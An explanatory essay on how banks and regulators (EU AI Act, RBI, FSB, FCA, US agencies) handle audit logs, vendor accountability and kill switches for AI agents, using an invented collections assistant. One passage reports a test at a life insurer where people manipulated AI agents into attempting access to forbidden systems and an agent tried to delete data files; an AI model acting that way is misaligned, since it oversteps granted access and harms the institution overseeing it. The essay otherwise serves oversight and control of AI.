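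The duties for credit systems apply only from December 2027, and they may not apply to the hypothetical assistant. Guda and colleagues note that the Act classes systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A tool that only spreads an existing debt over several months may not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also scored the customer's ability to borrow.

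In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4, a general rule on how brokers keep records, also covers messages sent by AI agents. If an agent sends a customer a message about the broker's business, the broker must keep it as a business communication for at least three years. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, a broker may either store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or use a system that preserves every change with its time and author so that the original can be recovered. A hash chain alone would not satisfy the second option, because it shows that an entry was changed but cannot restore the original.

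When US lenders refuse credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, also require them to give the specific principal reasons and accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this to AI in its Circular 2023-03, telling lenders that they could tick reasons on the regulation's sample form only if those were the real reasons.

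The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, so a lender should not cite it as current guidance. The lender still needs the same records because, as Guda and colleagues point out, the underlying requirement is in Regulation B itself, and the amendments that took effect in July 2026 left it unchanged. If its log contains only a score and the word "declined", the lender can't honestly write the letter. Regulation B generally doesn't treat measures on an account already in default as a refusal of credit, so the invented assistant's plans would probably not need such a letter, but a loan-scoring model's refusals would.

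### What is only advice

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that brokers store AI prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also tells firms to consider guardrails for agents. The report creates no new rules, although Guda and colleagues describe the guardrails as mandatory. But FINRA holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI has influenced, so a broker without records of prompts, outputs and model versions would find it hard to defend such a decision.

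Bengio and colleagues observe that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This seems a fair description of where practice is heading, but it would overstate existing law, because Article 12 requires automatic recording without mentioning protection against tampering. The message logs, hash chains and minute-by-minute entries from a stopped component are also recommended practice, as is the stop record, although a bank that couldn't say when it had stopped a faulty system would be in an awkward position with its supervisor.

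### How much to keep

Some engineers would record everything, because nobody knows before an incident which detail will matter. Storage would be manageable in the invented example, although the usual objection to recording everything is that it produces too much data. The system writes six entries for each customer, or 12,000 a day. If each entry takes up 8 kilobytes, that is 96 megabytes a day and 24 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days, which fits on a memory stick. Searching isn't a problem either. Guda and colleagues point out that when every entry has a case number, the time needed to reconstruct a case depends on the size of that case, not the size of the whole log.

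Privacy is a much better objection to keeping the log, which contains each customer's debts and income, and sometimes an illness or the loss of a job. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that logs can become a target because they may hold sensitive inputs, and that they need separate protection. A thief who couldn't get into the bank's account system might find the same information in a log that any programmer at the vendor can open. The bank should limit who may read the log and record each time somebody does.

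Vendors also have secrets to protect. The invented vendor may regard Instructions 15 as a valuable product and refuse to give the bank a copy. The vendor could instead record the version number and a fingerprint of the text, and keep the text for an independent auditor. In a dispute, the auditor could confirm that the instructions the vendor produced were the ones it had used on 14 October.

A log can also store fingerprints in place of customer data. In Guda and colleagues' design, the log holds fingerprints of each tool's inputs and outputs, and the model receives only a fixed set of fields, with codes in place of names and other personal details. Limiting the fields made the system less capable, because staff had to handle any case that depended on other information. A fingerprint can confirm that a document is the one the system used, but nobody can reconstruct the document from it. If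 the vendor logs only a fingerprint of row 500, the bank has to keep the morning file for as long as it might need to check that row.

How much a bank records should depend on what the system can do to people. For a tool that drafts letters, the bank could keep the user, the time, the version and the letter as sent. For the collections assistant, it should keep the full record of each plan change and message, because a customer may challenge any of them. It can record less about steps that lead to no action, such as a policy search that found nothing. After a stop, the bank should suspend all deletion until the investigation is over.

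The hardest choice is how long to keep the records. The AI Act's minimum of six months would be too short for a customer who received the late message in October and complained the following June. But data protection law may not let the bank keep details of her income indefinitely in case she complains. The bank can set different periods for different parts of the record. Once it has deleted the list that links case numbers to customers, it can keep times, versions and case numbers for years, because they reveal little about anyone. It can delete the text of the message and the details of the customer's finances when she no longer has a realistic chance of bringing a claim.

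Deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. Tallam suggests either keeping enough of the mathematical proof to verify the remaining entries, or accepting that nobody can check entries from before a certain date. A bank can also keep personal details in a separate file and put only their fingerprint into the chain, so that deleting the file leaves the chain intact. It should add a long random number to the details before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the file. A phone number has so few possible values that a computer could otherwise try them all until one matched.

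## Who answers for a system the institution cannot fully stop

The invented bank's records show that it ordered a stop at 10:00 and that the vendor's messaging service sent another 40 messages in the next five minutes. Nobody at the bank could have prevented those messages by then. But the 40 customers borrowed from the bank, and most of them have probably never heard of the vendor. If a customer relies on a wrong message and misses a payment, somebody has to correct the account, pay for any loss and explain the delayed stop to the supervisor.

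Financial supervisors nearly always hold the institution responsible for a system it cannot fully stop. Some people dispute whether this is fair when the institution controls only part of the system. They also disagree about whether supervisors should specify what kind of stop is required, since an institution that is held responsible will want to know in advance what would be good enough.

### Accountability for a model that another company runs

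Paragraph 8 of the Reserve Bank of India's June draft made an institution accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, including those it buys. The final guidance of 3 December keeps this position. According to Mint, foreign banks may rely on their group's central policies if these are at least as strict, but their local managers still answer for the models used in India.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a similar view. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good practice in AI and areas for improvement, without proposing new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA reiterated that firms using AI tools, including in communications and support, remain responsible for what happens to consumers. If the invented bank were British, it would answer for the 40 late messages much as it would for letters from its own office. Under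 the US agencies' 2023 guidance on vendors, a bank also remains responsible for tasks it outsources.

The best argument for keeping the bank responsible for a vendor's system is that its customers can't choose the vendor or read the contract. If responsibility passed to the vendor, a bank could get rid of its duties by signing an agreement and would have little reason to pay more for a careful vendor. Most financial supervisors also have much more power over banks than over software companies, so they might be unable to enforce a duty that fell only on the vendor.

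The objection is that a penalty can't improve something its target doesn't control. If only the vendor can halt the messages, fining the bank won't stop them sooner. The bank may respond by writing more policies and collecting more assurances from the vendor, which cost money without stopping the queue.

This objection leaves out how much the bank controls before anything goes wrong. The bank can't make the vendor respond faster, but it can limit how much work it hands over at a time. Suppose each wrong message costs the invented bank $25 to correct. When the bank orders the stop at 10:00, 1,520 of the day's 2,000 messages have yet to go out. If the vendor never responds, the bank could face $38,000 of extra corrections. If the bank had sent its file in batches of 120, waiting for each to finish before sending the next, it would face at most $3,000.

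That defence is weaker when the bank has no real choice. A vendor may add AI to a product the bank has used for ten years, and moving to another product may take two years. There may be only a few suppliers, a risk the Reserve Bank of India listed in paragraph 53 of its draft. Until it has moved, the bank can turn off the feature, if the vendor has provided a switch, or limit the customers it affects. If the bank can do neither, holding it responsible still protects customers but will do little to change the system.

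A bank can owe a customer compensation for a wrong message even if it took every sensible precaution, because the customer should not bear the loss. Punishing the bank or one of its managers is easier to justify when somebody failed to take those precautions. The FCA's examples of good practice include senior managers taking "reasonable steps" to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas. National Law Review reports that the regulator also found firms that had deployed AI tools before setting up governance, which left staff with no clear route for raising risks when they emerged.

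In the invented example, the bank closed its interface at once and had a contract under which the vendor stopped in five minutes. The bank should put things right for the 40 customers, but a supervisor would have little reason to punish it for the delay. If the bank had never asked how long the vendor would take, and 960 messages had gone out over two hours, a penalty would be much easier to justify.

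### What India kept and what it dropped

The Reserve Bank of India published a detailed draft and then decided how much to keep. The table compares the June draft with the final guidance as Mint and Kumari describe it.

| Subject | June draft | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Models from outside providers | The institution is accountable for their outcomes | Unchanged |
| Stopping a model | Ways to override, suspend or deactivate it, including kill switches | Kill switches remain, with no uniform standard |
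| Contracts with providers | Technical documents, audit rights, continuity and exit arrangements | The institution may adjust its requirements when information about a model isn't available |
| Provider withholds information | Identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting use | Identify the resulting risks and reduce them |
| Validation | Independent validation before and after deployment | Other methods allowed, and use before validation in exceptional circumstances with controls and approvals |
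| Approval of high-risk models | A committee of the board | A senior management committee |
| Retired models | At least ten years in the inventory | Each institution sets its own period |

Paragraph 60 of the draft, which mentioned kill switches, also called for people to supervise AI models and periodically review their outputs for anomalies. It set no time limit, didn't require a test of the stop, and didn't specify whether deactivating a model covers work the model has already finished. The invented bank could disable the model at 10:00 and meet the paragraph's literal terms, even if messages were still leaving the vendor's queue at noon.

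The final definition of a model makes this reading easier to defend because it excludes fixed-rule systems, and a messaging service that sends the next text in a queue is probably one of them. A careful bank would still govern the queue as part of the assistant, but a bank that wanted a narrow kill switch could cite the definition.

The draft's contract terms also lacked a right to suspend the service. In paragraph 48, the Reserve Bank of India asked institutions to secure audit rights for themselves and their supervisor, along with arrangements for continuity and exit. An institution could therefore be expected to have a kill switch for a hosted model without any contractual power to make the vendor use it. Because the draft's general provisions also covered third-party models, a supervisor could argue that the kill switch needs a matching contract term, but the institution would have to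 infer this.

Paragraph 43 asked institutions to plan for a model that becomes unavailable, performs worse or fails, with fallbacks such as manual work, substitution and backup arrangements. The same plan could cover a deliberate stop, which also makes the model unavailable. But a plan written for a failure at the vendor may assume that the vendor's software has stopped, and after a boundary stop that software may still be working through the day's queue.

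For a bank with an uncooperative vendor, the most practical advice in the central bank's draft was that institutions should deploy AI only where they could manage the risk effectively, and should consider limiting its use when a provider disclosed too little (paragraphs 50 and 51). Suppose the invented vendor refuses to explain how a stop reaches its message queue. The bank could send the messages itself and let the assistant only propose plans, or it could use the assistant only for customers whose next payment is at least two weeks away. Either limit would reduce the harm, and the bank wouldn't need the vendor's agreement.

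Under the final guidance, an institution that can't get information about a model may now adjust its contractual requirements. This is realistic for a small lender dealing with a large provider, but the missing information could be what the lender needs to know about stopping the model. The institution remains accountable and must reduce the risks that the missing information creates. A bank could misuse this flexibility by accepting the vendor's terms without also limiting how it uses the model, which would leave the bank with all the risk.

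Moving the approval of high-risk models from a board committee to senior managers could help or hurt. Managers meet more often and are more likely to know which vendor responds at night. But they may also have chosen the product and have targets that depend on it. According to Kumari, the board still approves the model risk policy and any material change to it, so directors could use that policy to bar managers from approving a hosted agent without evidence that its stop mechanism has been tested.

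The central bank dropped the ten-year period for keeping an institution's inventory of retired models and their documentation. The change did not cover the log of what a model did for each customer, so a lender could not rely on it to justify deleting that log.

### From "synthetic employees" to approval triggers

The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices reach far more countries than India's guidance but are not binding. In its June draft, the FSB called them a "menu" and said adopting them does not release an institution from its obligations under local law. The final report of 15 October keeps them voluntary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes a practical toolkit that firms can adapt to their own risks and build into their existing frameworks.

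Such advice can still affect how supervisors treat a bank. The law firm Skadden expected the June draft to influence supervisory practice and recommended that institutions compare their own governance with it (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). An examiner with no binding rule on agents may well start with the FSB's list when deciding what to ask.

The draft's definition of a kill switch ranged from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people, so it included all five stages in the invented bank's plan. That breadth makes sense for collections, where an immediate full stop may not be the best response. But a supervisor who asks only whether a bank has a kill switch will learn little, because one bank could answer yes if it can halt everything in five minutes, and another if it can move cases to its staff over a week.

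The draft made more specific suggestions for agents. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the consultation, picked out individual identifiers for agents, prohibited actions, approval checkpoints, dual authorisation for financial transactions, audit trails and kill switches. The draft also proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

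An approval threshold for single transactions would miss the fault in the invented example. Suppose every customer in the file owes $2,400, as the 500th does, and the bank requires approval for any change to a debt above $10,000. The assistant could change 720 plans in an hour, covering more than $1.7 million of debt, without asking for approval. It could also send the text messages without approval, because they have no transaction amount.

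The final report comes closer to solving this problem. The FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and it regards more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reports. The invented bank could set such a trigger by making the assistant pause after every 100 plan changes until an employee has checked a sample. The first pause would come after 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The bank could enforce the pause for plan changes at its own gateway, but the vendor would have to enforce it for messages.

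The FSB also dropped the idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees", which it had suggested in June as a way to adapt human-resources controls. The comparison has some merit, because employees and agents both need a named identity, limited permissions and a supervisor, but it is misleading when a bank has to stop an agent. A dismissed employee stops working, while an agent whose access the bank has revoked may have left scheduled jobs and queued messages on another company's machines. A supplier can also change an agent overnight by updating it.

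Calling an agent an employee could also suggest that it can share responsibility. A manager can sometimes blame an employee who ignored clear instructions, and the employee can be disciplined or sued, but an agent can't be held accountable in these ways. In its replacement wording, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank that accepts this warning has to limit what the assistant can do rather than trust it to understand what the collections department meant.

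One of the FSB's own case studies supports the warning. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that during testing at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into attempting to access systems they weren't permitted to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The case shows why an insurer should set boundaries before deployment instead of relying on a stop afterwards, although one insurer's test can't establish how often agents misbehave in daily use.

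Human supervision also has limits. The FSB shaped its June recommendations around what people can realistically review at scale and pointed banks towards using AI to monitor AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A monitoring program could watch the invented assistant's 20 actions a minute more easily than a person could. But if the monitor used the same model from the same provider, one faulty update might affect both. The bank would also answer for the monitor, which could be another system it only partly controls.

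Practice 12 asks institutions to manage their dependence on outside providers, with attention to performance, transparency, data quality, concentration in the supply chain and business continuity. DIGIT reports that the FSB added to its treatment of third-party risks after the consultation. All five subjects are relevant to a stop, but business continuity mainly concerns keeping a service running. The invented bank has the opposite problem, because its vendor keeps the service running when the bank needs it to stop.

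### The United States asks about shutdown without defining it

US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. Banks can still expect questions about how they control agents, because Reuters reported in October that examiners are asking banks how they would shut agents down and audit them.

There is a good reason for the exclusion. Model-risk guidance developed around programs that produce estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default, and an examiner can compare those estimates with what happened later. An agent also takes actions, so a bank needs to know which accounts the agent can change and how to stop it. Guidance written for estimates would suit agents poorly, and the agencies may prefer to learn from banks before writing something new.

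Meanwhile, a bank has to answer an examiner's question without a published standard. The invented bank could truthfully answer that it can close its interface to the assistant within a second, but that would omit the messages. A fuller answer would add that the vendor halts the messages in five minutes and that the provider may finish some requests, whose results the vendor then holds. The examiner can check this answer by asking for the log of the last drill. Without a standard, two examiners may still disagree about whether five minutes is acceptable.

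Banks can get some help from the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary resource that the US Treasury released in February 2026. It adapts the general AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finance. The NIST framework calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and for people assigned to use those mechanisms. It also calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems.

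A bank can use those two ideas to organise its answer to an examiner. NIST's reference to assigned responsibilities is particularly useful, since a deactivation mechanism does little good if nobody on the night shift is authorised to use it. But "deactivate" is as open to interpretation in the United States as it is in India. Under the general framework, each organisation decides whether deactivation covers a vendor's queue or a message that the model wrote 18 minutes earlier.

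### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further by making the company that builds a high-risk AI system responsible for making it stoppable. Article 14 requires these providers to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

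Article 26 covers the institution that uses the system. The institution must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Financial institutions can meet the separate duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

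It is sensible that the vendor has to build the means of stopping the system and the institution has to use it. This partly answers the objection that a bank can't be responsible for a stop control it didn't design. The Act doesn't remove the bank's responsibility, but it gives the bank a legal argument when a vendor claims that a stop would be too difficult.

It covers only part of finance. Besides credit scoring, the high-risk list includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Fraud screening and trading programs are not on the list when used for their usual financial purposes, and the invented assistant probably isn't either. The EU has also postponed the relevant duties, so vendors can lawfully sell a credit-scoring system without the Article 14 stop until December 2027.

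The Act's closest description of what a stop should achieve is a "safe state", but it doesn't define the term for a bank. If the hypothetical assistant were a high-risk system and halted after an hour, at least 240 customers would have a new plan but no message. One engineer might call this safe because nothing else is happening. Another might insist on sending the 240 messages, provided the plans are correct. The bank and the vendor should agree on what counts as safe before an incident and write it into the stop procedure.

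A vendor could also define the "AI system" narrowly. If it treats the messaging service as separate software, the button might halt the model while messages keep going out. Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to people, which favours a broader reading when the messages cause the harm. Still, a bank should name the messaging service in the contract rather than wait for a court to decide.

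### Which texts bind, and whom

These texts differ in legal force more than their wording suggests. A supervisor's guidance that uses "should" may influence a bank more than a law that uses "must" but doesn't cover the bank's product.

| Text | Legal force | What it provides on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for the financial uses listed | The provider builds a stop, and the institution suspends a risky system |
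| EU rules for algorithmic trading | Binding on investment firms | The firm can cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all venues |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding on financial institutions | Rights to end a contract, but no immediate remote stop |
| India's final guidance on models | Guidance, with no timetable | Kill switches that each institution designs |
| FSB's final report | Voluntary | Triggers for human approval of agents' actions |
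| US model-risk guidance of April 2026 | Guidance | Leaves out generative and agentic AI |
| FCA's examples of October 2026 | Illustrations of how to meet existing rules | Clear escalation routes and trained oversight staff |

Only the trading rule specifies what a stop must cover. It can do this because an unexecuted order is clearly defined and the firm knows which venues hold its orders. The other texts in the table don't specify whether a bank's stop must cover tasks in a vendor's queue, requests at the model provider or copies of customer data.

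The line between binding and advisory rules isn't always sharp. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk, so a bank that ignores them could face closer supervision. In paragraph 5 of its draft guidance, the Reserve Bank of India gave its binding directions priority over the guidance wherever the two conflicted.

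### The case for flexible principles

The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, responded to the FSB's consultation in July. GFMA (2026) welcomed the effort to promote a "globally consistent and coordinated approach". It also noted that its members have long used AI for a range of purposes and that generative and agentic AI are adding more.

That range is a good reason not to prescribe one stop for everything. Certavixx Technologies gives the example of a single model that drafts research summaries in one department, recommends credit decisions to a human underwriter in another and executes payments in a third. A fault in the payments work can do far more damage before anyone sees it. The company would set controls according to the system's authority, the harm it could do, whether that harm is reversible, how many other systems it connects to and how fast a fault could spread.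 A rule requiring a five-minute stop everywhere would be stricter than necessary for the summaries and much too slow for the payments.

Another reason is that a detailed technical rule written now would rely heavily on experience from pilots, and firms might have to keep following it after better methods appeared. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 percent of financial-sector respondents reported active use of agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots, Khaleej Times reports. Institutions also know their own systems better than a supervisor does, which is one reason to hold them accountable.

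A supervisor can leave the method open and still specify the result. The EU's trading rule requires a firm to be able to cancel orders but doesn't specify which software it must use. Flexibility also weakens the consistency that GFMA welcomed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that Hong Kong published its own AI framework for banks in the week the FSB finished its report. The FCA's examples followed on the Monday. A bank that operates in all these places may have to explain the same kill switch to several supervisors who mean different things by the term.

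### The case for a common minimum

The economic argument for a minimum standard is that a single bank may not be able to justify paying for a good stop mechanism, even when it would save the vendor's clients money as a group. Suppose it would cost the invented vendor $300,000 to build a command that halts messages in five minutes instead of two hours. In one incident, the command would prevent 920 wrong messages and save the bank $23,000, at $25 each. A bank that paid for the work alone would need 14 incidents to recover the cost.

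The same fault at forty banks would cause 36,800 avoidable messages, or $920,000 in corrections. If the banks split the cost of the command equally, each would pay $7,500 and recover it in one incident. But each bank would prefer the others to pay, and the vendor has little reason to pay if its contracts leave the cost of corrections with the banks. A supervisor could solve this by expecting every bank to have such a stop, because the vendor would then lose clients if it didn't offer one. A contract that made the vendor pay for messages it sends after a stop would have a similar effect, but a small bank can rarely negotiate that term.

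A clear standard can also make adoption easier. Ajay Sirikonda, a partner at the consulting firm EY India, told Business Standard (*RBI's AI risk framework to strengthen governance, oversight of AI models*) that banks had held back from AI partly because they didn't know what was permissible, and that the June draft would speed up adoption for most uses. Sirikonda works in risk management services, which banks are likely to need to meet new rules, so his optimism calls for some caution. But his point about uncertainty is plausible, because a manager who knows what the supervisor will accept can approve a product with more confidence.

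Opponents of a minimum standard worry that vendors would do no more than it requires. If the standard were five minutes, a vendor that could build a system that stops in 30 seconds would have little reason to do so. A bank might also pass a test of its listed systems while ignoring an unlisted agent added last month. And if large vendors refused to meet the standard in a small country, its banks could lose useful products that their foreign competitors kept.

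These are good objections to a single time limit but much weaker ones to a minimum standard of evidence. A supervisor could require each institution to state what halts and what keeps running when it stops a system, how long each part took in the last drill, and who may give the order. The invented bank would report that plan changes stop within a second and messages within five minutes, that up to 30 model requests may finish, and that the vendor keeps two copies of the customer file. A bank with a slower vendor would report two hours. That bank could still use the product, but its supervisor would know to ask why it was sending 2,000 names at once.

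A bank that already runs drills could produce such statements with little effort, and they would suit a letter-drafting tool as well as a payments agent. They would also provide common terms for India's kill switches and the American examiners' questions without forcing every institution to buy the same equipment. The supervisor could later set stricter limits for uses where the reports revealed a serious problem.

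Banks could fill in the form without testing anything. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, argues in its *Response to Consultation* that independent assessors can see gaps behind the claims organisations make about themselves. EthicAI sells such assessments, but a bank's written statement about its vendor's queue is only as reliable as the test it is based on. Supervisors could attend a few drills a year, starting with the vendors that serve the most banks, and measure the times themselves.
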